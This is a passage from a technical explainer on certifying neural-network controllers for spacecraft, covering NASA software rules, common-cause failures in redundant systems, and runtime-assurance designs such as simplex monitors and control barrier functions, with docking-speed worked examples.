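**Each requirement leads to identifiable code.** Engineers can link every requirement to a network, but all the links end at the same file of weights, so even a complete record is almost useless. Tracing from the code back to the requirements is harder still. NASA wants reviewers to compare code with requirements partly to keep out behaviour that nobody specified. Reviewers could do this for the braking network, because its last three units only create the gap. In a network with hundreds of units and many inputs,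 a single unit may affect the output in many situations, so reviewers usually cannot identify the part that serves no requirement.

This assumption is also weak for some conventional software. No single line of code keeps a spacecraft stable, because stability depends on the whole control loop and the physics of the vehicle. Unwanted behaviour can also come from interactions between components that are each correct. Even so, engineers can normally say what each component is for, which narrows the search when something goes wrong.

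**A small change to a trained network can spoil behaviour that was already correct.** Suppose an engineer tries to repair the braking network by raising one weight from 10 to 11. At *x* = 5, where the fault is worst, the braking is still zero. At *x* = 8, it rises from the correct value of 8 to 11, and at *x* = 10 it rises from 10 to 15. Retraining to correct one kind of mistake can alter every weight at once, so engineers have little basis for deciding which old test results still count. The prudent course is to repeat all the tests.

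NASA warns that changes to conventional software "can often have ripple effects throughout the system", so it needs regression testing too. With conventional software, however, engineers can look up which components use the one they changed. This helps them choose which tests to repeat, although they may miss an indirect effect.

**Engineers also use a test to judge nearby inputs.** No one can test every speed, so testers pick a few typical values and the values on either side of each limit. They expect the software to treat the speeds in between alike, because the code applies the same rule to them. The braking network, however, was correct at 2 and 8 but wrong at 5. Its four switching points are visible in the formula, but those of a large network depend on combinations of many inputs and are much harder to find. A camera network may have an input for every pixel, so even a very large set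 of test images covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

Conventional software can also fail abruptly. Tashakkor cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a case in which engineers reused software without testing it properly for its new purpose. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, its sideways speed produced a number larger than the software could store. The code had worked on Ariane 4, which never reached such values. However, an engineer can find a limit on the size of a number by reading the code or using tools to search for it, whereas reading a network's weights does not reveal where the network will fail.

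How badly the assumptions fail depends on the network. Engineers can write down most of the requirements for a small docking controller with few inputs, and they can explore much of its behaviour. All four assumptions fit poorly for a network that interprets images.

### What still applies to a network

Much of the two rulebooks applies unchanged to trained networks, and both organisations cover machine learning in separate guidance. A hazard analysis of the whole system determines whether software is safety-critical, so a controller that fires thrusters near a crewed station is safety-critical whether a person wrote it or a training algorithm produced it.

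Most of the protective design rules apply to the software around the network. That software can check that a range measurement is physically possible before passing it to the network, and that a thrust command is within limits before sending it to the thrusters. NASA also requires safety-critical software to detect accidental changes to its memory and recover to a safe state. This matters for a network because radiation in space can flip a stored bit and alter a weight. These checks would not have caught the braking fault, because zero is a valid braking command.

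The program that runs the network is conventional software, so coverage, complexity limits and code reviews are as useful for it as for any other program. They can catch a programmer's mistake, such as skipping the last unit in a layer. Timing may even be easier to check than usual. ECSS requires developers to prove that every task will finish before its deadline in the worst case, and a typical control network's running time varies little because it performs nearly the same calculation whatever its inputs.

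Configuration management also works for trained networks, provided that engineers apply it to everything that shaped the network. NASA's list of items to control already includes data, models, tools and scripts. For a network, these include the weights, the training data or simulator, the reward function, the training program and the random numbers that training started from. Without them, engineers could not reproduce the network or explain how it differs from the previous one. NASA also requires acceptance tests, under both normal and abnormal conditions, for any data sent up to a spacecraft that affects how its software behaves. New weights therefore need these tests, even if the program that uses them stays the same.

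The rules on tools are harder to apply. NASA requires projects to validate their software development tools and the simulations they use to qualify software for flight. It also requires automatically generated code to pass the same checks as handwritten code. Training resembles automatic code generation because no person writes the result. But a conventional code generator starts from a model that describes the intended behaviour, so engineers can compare the generated code with that model. A reward function or a set of examples does not describe the behaviour in the same detail. Showing that a training program works as designed is worthwhile, but it does not show that the network it produces is safe.

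Independent review may matter more for networks than for ordinary code. Developers who retrain a network after seeing test results can end up fitting it to those tests. Reviewers can avoid this problem by writing their own scenarios and keeping them from the developers until the weights are final. If the developers retrain after seeing the results, the reviewers need new scenarios.

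## Redundant computers and shared mistakes

Reviews and tests never find every fault, so engineers also design spacecraft to keep working after something breaks. The usual method is *redundancy*, which means carrying more than one of whatever the crew cannot do without. Redundancy protects well against parts wearing out but much less against software mistakes, because every copy of a program contains the same ones.

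### What the human-rating rules require

NASA requires crewed vehicles to have a *failure tolerance* of at least one, so that no single failure causes a catastrophe. Engineers decide from the design and its hazards whether one is enough, and whether the spare should be another copy (similar redundancy) or a different design that does the same job (dissimilar redundancy).

The Soyuz capsule has a dissimilar backup for its return to Earth. If the main attitude control system fails, the capsule can fall along a simpler ballistic path. One crew came home from the ISS this way after a system failure. They landed short of the target and had to wait for recovery teams to find them, but they survived.

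Emergency equipment does not count towards failure tolerance, because it does not prevent the original failure. A launch abort, for example, may save the crew after a rocket explodes, but it does not stop the explosion. The vehicle's main structure does not need a spare if engineers build it to approved standards and safety margins.

NASA does not consider redundancy sufficient by itself. Extra equipment adds weight and complexity, which can make the whole vehicle less safe. Even two quite different systems will both fail if their power runs through a single conduit and something cuts it.

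Bayt describes the "most insidious failure mode" for software as every computer running the same program encountering the same unexpected condition. The computers may fail all at once or one after another, and comparing them will not identify the fault because none differs from the others. The preferred approach in HEOMD-003 is a second set of capabilities that can control the hazard completely, possibly with different software. If there is enough time before the catastrophe, a programme may instead plan to restart or repair the software. Otherwise, it must justify accepting the risk.

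### The arithmetic of a common cause

Identical computers are a good defence against hardware faults because each one has its own chips and connections. If radiation flips a bit in one of three computers, the other two will probably be unaffected and can outvote it. But a programming error is in all three from the start, and the same inputs will trigger it in each.

Suppose that a spacecraft has two channels, each a complete set of equipment for one job, and that each fails on 1 flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on 1 flight in 100 million. Now let *p* be the probability that one channel fails, and *β* the share of its failures with a common cause that defeats both. The probability of losing both is

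*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term represents failures from a common cause, and the second represents coincidental failures. If *β* is 5%, the common cause contributes 5 in a million and coincidence about 9 in a billion.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability of losing both channels |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | 2 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 5 in a million |
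| All | 100 in a million |

A common cause behind 5% of failures therefore makes the pair about 500 times less reliable than simple multiplication suggests. A third channel would hardly help, because it reduces only the second term. For a programming error in identical software, *β* is 100% and the spare gives no protection. Engineers must therefore analyse how each component can fail and also look separately for common causes, as NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) provides for.

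### Two flights that copies could not save

On its first flight, Ariane 5 carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby. The software in each unit treated a number too large to store as a sign of broken hardware and shut the unit down. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The engine nozzles swung to their limit, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

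Shutting down a broken unit is sensible when the other unit still works. On this flight the hardware was fine, but the designers' rule shut down both units because the software did not handle one number. The calculation that failed was not needed after lift-off.

Boeing's Starliner capsule had a different kind of shared error on its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019. It read the time from its rocket at the wrong point in the countdown, which set its mission clock about 11 hours off. Any number of identical computers would have used the same wrong time. After separation, the software behaved as if the flight had reached a later stage, so the capsule missed the engine burn that should have put it in orbit and wasted propellant on precise pointing. Controllers had trouble sending commands at first, and by the time they had raised the orbit, the capsule could no longer reach the ISS.

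While Starliner was still in orbit, engineers found a second error, in the software for discarding the service module before re-entry. The error could have made the module hit the capsule, and they corrected it only hours before landing.

### Separately written backups

During launch and landing, four of the Space Shuttle's computers ran identical software and compared results. A fifth computer of the same type ran simpler backup software from a different company, and the crew could switch to it by pressing a button. No crew ever did so in flight, so there is no record of how well the backup would have worked in an emergency.

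A backup computer can itself cause trouble. In April 1981 NASA called off its first attempt to launch a Shuttle because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. Engineers had to work out why the two sets of software disagreed before they could be used together. The cause was a timing error that had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing when the crew's computers were first started.

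NASA's *Avionics and Software* (2026) describes four identical flight computer modules on Orion, the capsule that carries Artemis crews. Each module duplicates its operations and constantly compares the results. If the results differ, the module stops sending commands, resets itself, gets the current state from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds. Orion uses the output of the first healthy module on a priority list rather than taking a vote among the four, according to *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026).

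This design relies on a faulty module going silent, which is likely after a radiation hit because the outputs of the module's two halves will differ. But a programming error gives both halves the same wrong answer, so the module keeps sending it. Prokop (2023), NASA's technical fellow for software, noted that very little literature describes how real-time flight software fails. She therefore surveyed past failures to determine whether the software went silent or gave wrong output, and whether a reboot would have fixed the problem.

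Orion's backup flight software protects it against programming errors. An independent team wrote this simplified software, which runs on a different type of computer with a different operating system. It can take over if all four main modules fail, and can complete a re-entry or a major engine burn by itself. It could probably also survive a design flaw in the main computers, which the Shuttle's backup could not have done.

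Different computers may still depend on the same power supply. On Artemis I, the uncrewed 2022 flight, Orion's electrical system had 24 power distribution anomalies, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). NASA traced them to radiation and responded with software changes and operational workarounds. The auditors warned that risk would remain without a permanent hardware fix.

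Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. In its initial assessment, NASA (2026) reported that Orion splashed down 2.9 miles from its target and entered the atmosphere within one mile per hour of the predicted speed. The assessment lists no computer failure and does not mention the backup software. The flight is good evidence that Orion's normal guidance works, but it does not show whether the backup would work if the main system failed.

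### An experiment with 27 programs

Orion's designers are counting on separately written programs to fail in different circumstances. *N-version programming* takes this idea further by running several such programs together and accepting the answer most of them give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently.

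Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. The students did not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers had removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

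Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at 99% confidence.

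The last two rows below are calculated from the published counts and show how this would have affected a voting system. A vote counts as lost whenever two of the three programs fail.

| | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | About 126 | 1,255 |
| Chance that another program, picked at random, fails when one has failed | 0.05% | 1.8% |
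| Lost votes per million tests, with three programs picked at random | About 1 | About 37 |

An average program failed on about 702 tests, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. A safety analysis that assumed independence would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of voting.

The shared faults were mostly subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie in a straight line with the corner point in the middle. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Ordinary testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave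 the common ones.

The programmers were students, but Knight and Leveson noted that many had worked as professionals, and that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. A common education did not explain the result either, since the shared faults they examined all involved programs from both universities. A stronger objection than the use of students is that the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson accepted that the result might not extend to other software, and said that it did not show N-version programming to be useless.

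Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of making inaccurate statements about the work. Regardless of this dispute, a designer who claims that programs fail independently needs evidence for it. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot supply this evidence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in 100 million runs, engineers would need about 300 million realistic runs without a joint failure.

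### Networks with the same blind spots

Copies of a trained network have the same weights, so they make the same errors. Three copies of the braking network described earlier would all fail to brake at *x* = 5, so a vote among them would not detect the failure.

Engineers can train several networks separately from different random starting numbers, and the results will differ somewhat. But networks that learn from the same pictures or the same simulator have more in common than the 27 programs did. Training data largely takes the place of a specification, and Knight and Leveson found shared failures even after they had refined their specification.

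Three networks that detect boulders on the Moon might each miss 1% of them. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would miss about 0.03%. But if 0.2% of boulders lay in a kind of deep shadow absent from the training pictures, and all three networks missed every one of those, the vote would miss about 0.22%, seven times as many. Disagreement between the networks would be a useful warning elsewhere, but in these shadows all three would report clear ground. If the test pictures also lacked deep shadows, engineers would not discover the problem before the landing.

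Measurements of much larger networks suggest that this concern is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% figure can't be applied to a small docking controller, but it is a reason not to assume that networks from different suppliers will make independent mistakes.

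The same caution applies to ordinary programs that language models write. N-version programming used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have begun to experiment with producing many from one specification. If one model writes them all, the mistakes it tends to make may appear in every version.

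Giving the computers different kinds of information is a more promising way to keep them from making the same mistakes. A laser sensor supplies its own light, so it may detect a boulder that shadows hide from a camera. Dust might still hide the boulder from both. To measure how much the second sensor adds, engineers can test both systems on the same ground and count the boulders that both miss, rather than multiplying their separate failure rates.

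## The simplex architecture and runtime assurance

A backup can have a simpler job than the system it protects. Programs that vote must all give the right answer, so each is about as complicated as the others. A program that only has to keep a spacecraft from hitting anything can be much simpler, and engineers can check it much more thoroughly. In the *simplex architecture*, a form of runtime assurance, an unverified *primary controller* such as a neural network normally commands the vehicle. A simpler, trusted *backup controller* takes over when the primary controller's commands would make the vehicle unsafe.

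### From factories to aircraft

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the simplex architecture for machinery that was too expensive to stop. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose manager blocked an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had shut down the whole process. Voting among redundant computers did not make upgrades easier. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded two and the new software had a bug, the two faulty computers outvoted the one still running the old software.

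Sha and colleagues let the computers disagree, provided that each kept the machinery within the same safety limits. They compared this to an airliner's pressurised cabin and oxygen masks, which work differently but both keep the passengers alive. They demonstrated the approach with a computer that balanced a rod upright, and invited the audience to put bugs in its software while it ran. They reported that the bugs could not make the balancing worse. A rod on a bench has simple, well-known physics, so the demonstration is weak evidence about how hard it would be to build a suitable backup for a spacecraft.

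*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explained it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but engineers have proved a slow one correct. To get results that are always correct and usually fast, the computer can run the fast program, check that the list is in order, and use the slow program if the check fails or time runs out.

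A flight computer often cannot check a command in this way, because nobody knows what the correct command would be. But it can check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. Under Sha's rule, the computer rejects any command that fails this test and accepts the others without knowing whether they are correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 airliner as a practical example. Its sophisticated main flight control software should stay within the conditions that a simpler second controller, which uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, can handle.

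### The four parts

- **The primary controller** does the vehicle's normal work. It can be a neural network, a complicated program or a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine.
- **The backup controller** only keeps the vehicle safe. It may fly slowly or waste fuel.
- **The monitor** compares the vehicle's state, and often the proposed command, with the safety limits.
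- **The decision logic** chooses which controller's command reaches the thrusters, and when the primary controller gets control back.

### Within the limits but already doomed

The *constraint set* contains every state that obeys the safety limits at this moment. For a docking craft, the state is its distance from the port and its speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the port as a wall that the craft may reach only at zero speed. (Allowing contact at 0.1 metres per second would change the speed limit below by only about 0.5%.)

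Imagine that the craft is 50 metres from the port and can decelerate at no more than 0.01 metres per second squared. If *v* is its speed, *a* its greatest deceleration and *d* its distance from the port, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. It can therefore stop in time only if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

At 50 metres, the speed limit is the square root of 2 × 0.01 × 50, or 1.0 metre per second.

At 1.2 metres per second, the craft would need 72 metres to stop. It is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but even with full braking it would strike the port 54 seconds later at about 0.66 metres per second. Progress was in a similar situation at Mir when the commander began to brake continuously.

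The *safe set* contains only the states from which some available control law can keep the system within its limits indefinitely, so it excludes these doomed states. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it while that controller is running. In this example, the safe set is forward invariant under full braking. As the craft slows, *v*² and 2*ad* fall by the same amount, so if *v*² starts no greater than 2*ad*, it stays that way.

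Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary for a *double integrator*, an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly. They put the obstacle at zero, so the position *x*<sub>1</sub> is negative during the approach. They also scale the greatest acceleration to 1, which makes the fastest safe speed √(−2*x*<sub>1</sub>). The docking craft's acceleration is also 1 if time is measured in units of ten seconds. At 50 metres the formula then gives 10 metres per ten seconds, which is again 1.0 metre per second.

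The monitor has to act at the edge of the safe set or earlier. If it waited until the craft reached the edge of the constraint set, it would act at the moment of impact. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on a 2001 article by Sha, compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. If the backup is weaker than the craft's best manoeuvre, the monitor must use a smaller set. With a backup that brakes at half strength, the speed limit at 50 metres falls to about 0.7 metres per second.

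### What a delay costs

Braking never starts instantly. If the craft coasts for *t* seconds first, it must fit both the coasting and the braking into the distance it has:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*, so *v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*.

A faulty primary controller might not coast. It might accelerate towards the port until the backup takes over, which lowers the limit further.

| Delay before braking | Speed limit at 50 m if the craft coasts | Speed limit if it accelerates at 0.01 m/s² |
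|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 0.95 m/s | 0.90 m/s |
| 60 seconds | 0.57 m/s | 0.11 m/s |

A 5-second delay hardly matters if the craft coasts. If a person needed a minute to notice the problem and respond, the craft would be limited to little more than half speed, or about a ninth of full speed if the controller might accelerate during that minute. The conservative docking profile described earlier allows only 0.05 metres per second at this distance, so a craft following it could coast for more than 16 minutes before it had to brake.

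Engineers should therefore include the delay when calculating the safe set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods of designing backups because they have no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous path.

### Why safety does not depend on the primary controller

Suppose the monitor checks a new command every 5 seconds, and the craft is 50 metres away and moving at 0.95 metres per second. The monitor calculates where each possible command would leave the craft at the next check.

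| Command for the next 5 seconds | Distance left | Speed | Speed limit there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 0.01 m/s² | 45.1 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.950 m/s | Reject |
| Coast | 45.3 m | 0.95 m/s | 0.951 m/s | Accept |
| Brake at 0.01 m/s² | 45.4 m | 0.90 m/s | 0.953 m/s | Accept |

After coasting, the craft could still stop about 12 centimetres from the port. If the primary controller commanded it to accelerate, the backup would brake instead.

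The same reasoning proves the general case. Let *S* be a set of states that lies inside the constraint set and is forward invariant under the backup controller.

1. The vehicle starts in *S*.
2. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. If that state is in *S*, the command goes ahead, and the vehicle is in *S* at the next check.
4. If that state is outside *S*, the backup commands the vehicle instead. Because *S* is forward invariant under the backup, the vehicle is again in *S* at the next check.
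5. In both cases the next check begins in *S*, so the vehicle never leaves *S* and never breaks a limit.

The proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands, so it holds whether the controller is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof. Even the faulty braking network described earlier could fly with such a monitor, because the backup would brake whenever the network's failure to brake became dangerous.

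The proof does, however, need all of these assumptions:

- The vehicle is in *S* when the monitor starts work.
- The limits cover every harm that matters, and the state includes everything the backup needs. Hobbs and colleagues include fuel in one spacecraft example. Without it, a primary controller could obey the speed limit while using up the propellant needed for braking.
- The sensors measure the state correctly, or a safety margin covers their errors.
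- The model predicts the next state correctly, or a margin covers its errors and any outside disturbance.
- The vehicle obeys the limits between checks as well as at them.
- *S* really is forward invariant under the backup, with the thrust that the vehicle actually has.
- The monitor, decision logic and backup do what their designers intended.
- The primary controller can affect the vehicle only through commands that the monitor checks, and it cannot corrupt the trusted parts. Sha calls this *protection*.
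- The trusted parts finish their work on time, even if the primary controller stalls (*timeliness*).
- The trusted parts survive the faults that the design is supposed to tolerate (*fault tolerance*).

Engineers can prove some of these assumptions mathematically. *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016) proves that a small satellite's combined pointing system never violates a set of rules about actuator limits. Other assumptions, such as sensor accuracy, depend on physical evidence.

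Even when every assumption holds, the proof shows only that the craft will stay safe. If the network keeps proposing dangerous commands, the craft may stop short of the port every time and never dock.

### Calculating the safe set before or during flight

Engineers can work out a safe set before the flight and store it as a formula, such as *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. For more complicated systems, they often look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling while the backup is in control. Once the quantity is below a given value, it stays below, so the states below that value form a forward invariant set. In Sha's method this set is an ellipsoid, and engineers look for the largest one that fits within the limits. The ellipsoid may leave out many safe states, which makes the backup take over sooner than necessary. If the state has many variables, finding a useful set can be impractical.

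The alternative is to simulate the backup during the flight. At each check, the onboard computer predicts the state after the primary controller's command and simulates what the backup would do from there. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays within the limits and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know the vehicle can stay in safely. For example, a car can stop at the side of the road, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can drift around another on a closed path without using its thrusters. Because the vehicle can stay in the backup set indefinitely, a finite simulation is enough to show that it can stay safe.

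In the docking example, the computer would simulate 95 seconds of braking after the craft had coasted and find that the craft stopped just short of the port. If the craft had accelerated instead, it would need 50 metres to stop but have only 45.1.

Simulation adapts more easily if an obstacle moves or the vehicle's behaviour changes, since engineers can update the model without finding a new set. But it needs more computing power in flight, and its errors tend to grow as it predicts further ahead. It also checks only selected moments along the path, so engineers need to add a safety margin to cover what happens between them.

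With simulation, even the backup controller can be unverified. The computer stores the last backup plan that passed the check, and the vehicle follows that plan if the backup's next one is unsafe. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) applies this method to cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control). In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The method still depends on the simulation and the checks being correct.

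### When to return control

An *unlatched* system returns control to the primary controller as soon as the danger condition ends, while a *latched* system keeps the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as reaching a certain position or receiving a person's approval. Auto GCAS, the system that saved the F-16 student, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

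Unlatched switching can cause *chatter*. Suppose the network keeps commanding full acceleration at the edge of the safe set. The backup brakes for one step, the network regains control, and one step later the backup has to brake again. This could wear out the thrusters, even though the craft never leaves the safe set. Latching prevents chatter but gives up more of the primary controller's performance. The safety proof covers both designs, because the backup can keep the craft in *S* for any length of time.

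Engineers can also try to limit how often the backup takes over. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to design switching logic that keeps the primary controller active as long as possible while the system remains provably correct.

### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

A simplex system has to choose between one controller's command and the other's. A filter based on a *control barrier function* can make a smaller correction. The function, *h*, measures how much margin the vehicle has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at the edge. For the docking craft during its approach,

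*h* = 2*ad* − *v*².

The filter limits how fast the margin *h* may shrink. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate decreases as *h* does and reaches zero at the edge, so the vehicle cannot cross it.

Let *u*<sub>des</sub> be the primary controller's command and *u* the command that the filter sends to the thrusters. Hobbs and colleagues write the general problem as

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

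subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0,

where *u* must also be a command that the actuators can carry out. Here *f*(*x*) describes how the state changes without any command, and *g*(*x*)*u* is the effect of the command. The term before the plus sign that precedes *α* is therefore the rate at which *h* changes. The function *α* increases with *h* and equals zero when *h* is zero, and engineers choose it to set how early and how gently the filter acts. The computer solves this small optimisation problem, a *quadratic programme*, at every step.

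For the docking craft, let *u* be its acceleration towards the port, so that a negative value means braking. The margin changes at the rate −2*v*(*a* + *u*). If *α*(*h*) = *γh*, where *γ* is a positive constant, the filter must

minimise (*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>)²

subject to −2*v*(*a* + *u*) + *γ*(2*ad* − *v*²) ≥ 0 and −*a* ≤ *u* ≤ *a*.

Full braking, *u* = −*a*, satisfies these conditions everywhere in the safe set, so the problem always has a solution. The table shows the results 50 metres from the port when *γ* is 0.05 per second and the primary controller commands full acceleration.

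| Speed | Command after filtering | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | +0.0100 m/s² | No change |
| 0.8 m/s | +0.0013 m/s² | Slight acceleration |
| 0.9 m/s | −0.0047 m/s² | Braking at about half strength |
| 1.0 m/s | −0.0100 m/s² | Full braking |

A simplex system with no delay would allow full acceleration until just below 1.0 metre per second and then switch to full braking. The filter starts earlier and changes the command gradually, which avoids chatter. The drawback is that the craft usually stays a little further inside the safe set. The filter also chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one at each moment, which may not give the fastest or most fuel-efficient docking overall.

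Not every description of the safety limit works as a barrier function. If *h* were only the distance to the port, its rate of change would depend only on the present speed. The filter could not immediately alter that rate by adjusting the command, so engineers must include the speed in *h* or use a more advanced form of the method. In theory, a filter with a suitable precomputed *h* needs no separate backup controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend one in case the optimisation fails to find a solution.

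### What ASTM F3269 asks of designers

The standards organisation ASTM International publishes an aviation standard for runtime assurance, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), updates one from 2017. ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and says it may also suit parts of crewed ones. Its scope does not mention spacecraft, so a space programme would have to justify using it.

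The standard's *complex function* is the primary controller, and its *recovery function* is the backup. The standard also adds an *input manager*, which checks data before the trusted parts use it. For instance, the input manager would reject a compass heading of 500 degrees, and it can check whether several measurements are physically consistent with each other. A person may serve as either the complex or the recovery function.

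Designers must define two boundaries. Crossing the *trigger threshold* activates the recovery function, and crossing the *predefined bounds* means that the system has failed. If the docking craft's threshold at 50 metres were 0.95 metres per second and its bound 1.0, an approach could go in four ways:

- The craft stays below the threshold, and the network remains in command.
- The craft crosses the threshold, the backup slows it down, and the network gets control back.
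- The backup keeps the craft within the bounds but cannot return control, perhaps because the network is still misbehaving.
- The backup cannot keep the craft within the bounds, and runtime assurance has failed.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery, including the time needed to choose and start the recovery function. They must also calculate the system's *coverage*. Let *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the conditions in which each recovery function can keep the vehicle safe, and *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> and so on those in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour. The coverage is

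(*R*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *R*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (*M*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *M*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …).

At least one recovery function and at least one monitor must work. If a backup can stop a craft from any distance up to 500 metres but the monitor's radar works only within 200 metres, the system protects the craft only within 200 metres. The designer must add another monitor or keep the network from flying the craft beyond that distance.

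Runtime assurance shifts the work of assurance to the monitor, switch and recovery function. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that these parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. This is easier to achieve when they are simple, and a rule such as *v*² ≤ 2*ad* suits the ordinary software standards far better than a neural network does. The standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is close to what Sha and colleagues wanted for factories.

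Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that learns during flight and has two layers of backup. The first is an automatic recovery function, and the second is the pilot, who can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against using it if a simple controller could do the job or engineers could test the primary controller exhaustively. The extra parts cost money, need their own evidence and can themselves fail.

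### Retraining the network in flight

In the traditional simplex architecture, once the backup takes over, it stays in command for the rest of the operation, so the vehicle is safe but may not finish its mission. Returning control to the network does not help if the network repeats its mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues address both problems by retraining the network while the backup is in command.

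During this time the network runs in *shadow mode*. It keeps proposing commands, but none of them reaches the vehicle. The computer simulates one step of each proposed command. Commands that would have taken the vehicle to a state from which the backup could not recover it receive a large penalty, and the others receive a reward based on performance. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights.

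Phan and colleagues describe two ways to decide when to return control to the network, both of which reduce chatter. The computer can simulate the retrained network for a number of steps and return control if the network would not trigger the backup, or it can wait until the vehicle is well away from the switching boundary. Neither choice affects safety, as long as the computer never returns control in a state where the network's next command would trigger the backup.

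An experiment with a simulated balancing rod shows why the penalties matter. Phan and colleagues trained some networks by replacing each unsafe command with the backup's safe one and training only on the replacement. They trained others by penalising the unsafe command itself. Each network trained for a million time steps, and they then tested it from the same 1,000 random starting positions for up to 500 steps each.

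| Training method | Runs with an unsafe command | Average length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Replace unsafe commands | 1,000 of 1,000 | About 15 steps |
| Penalise unsafe commands | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |

The table combines two training algorithms, which gave almost the same results. The networks that learned only from safe replacements never received a bad score for their own unsafe commands, and they kept producing such commands. A developer who trains a network behind a safety filter could make the same mistake and end up with a network that constantly depends on the filter. But the rod is a small problem, and a thousand successful runs do not rule out rare failures.

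Retraining in flight weakens assurance because the network controlling the vehicle is no longer the one engineers tested on the ground. The safety proof still holds, since it never depended on the weights, but the evidence that the network could complete its mission no longer fully applies. Retraining is also known to risk spoiling correct behaviour. Phan and colleagues partly address this by keeping the network's original training examples and replacing them gradually, which made the network change more steadily. Their method also assumes that both controllers can observe the vehicle's full state, which a spacecraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors.

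## What runtime assurance depends on

A monitor and a backup controller can provably keep a vehicle safe with any primary controller, however badly trained. But the monitor needs accurate measurements, and the backup needs somewhere safe to take the vehicle. People also have to leave the system switched on, and the limits it enforces have to cover the harm that matters.

### One camera for the controller and the monitor

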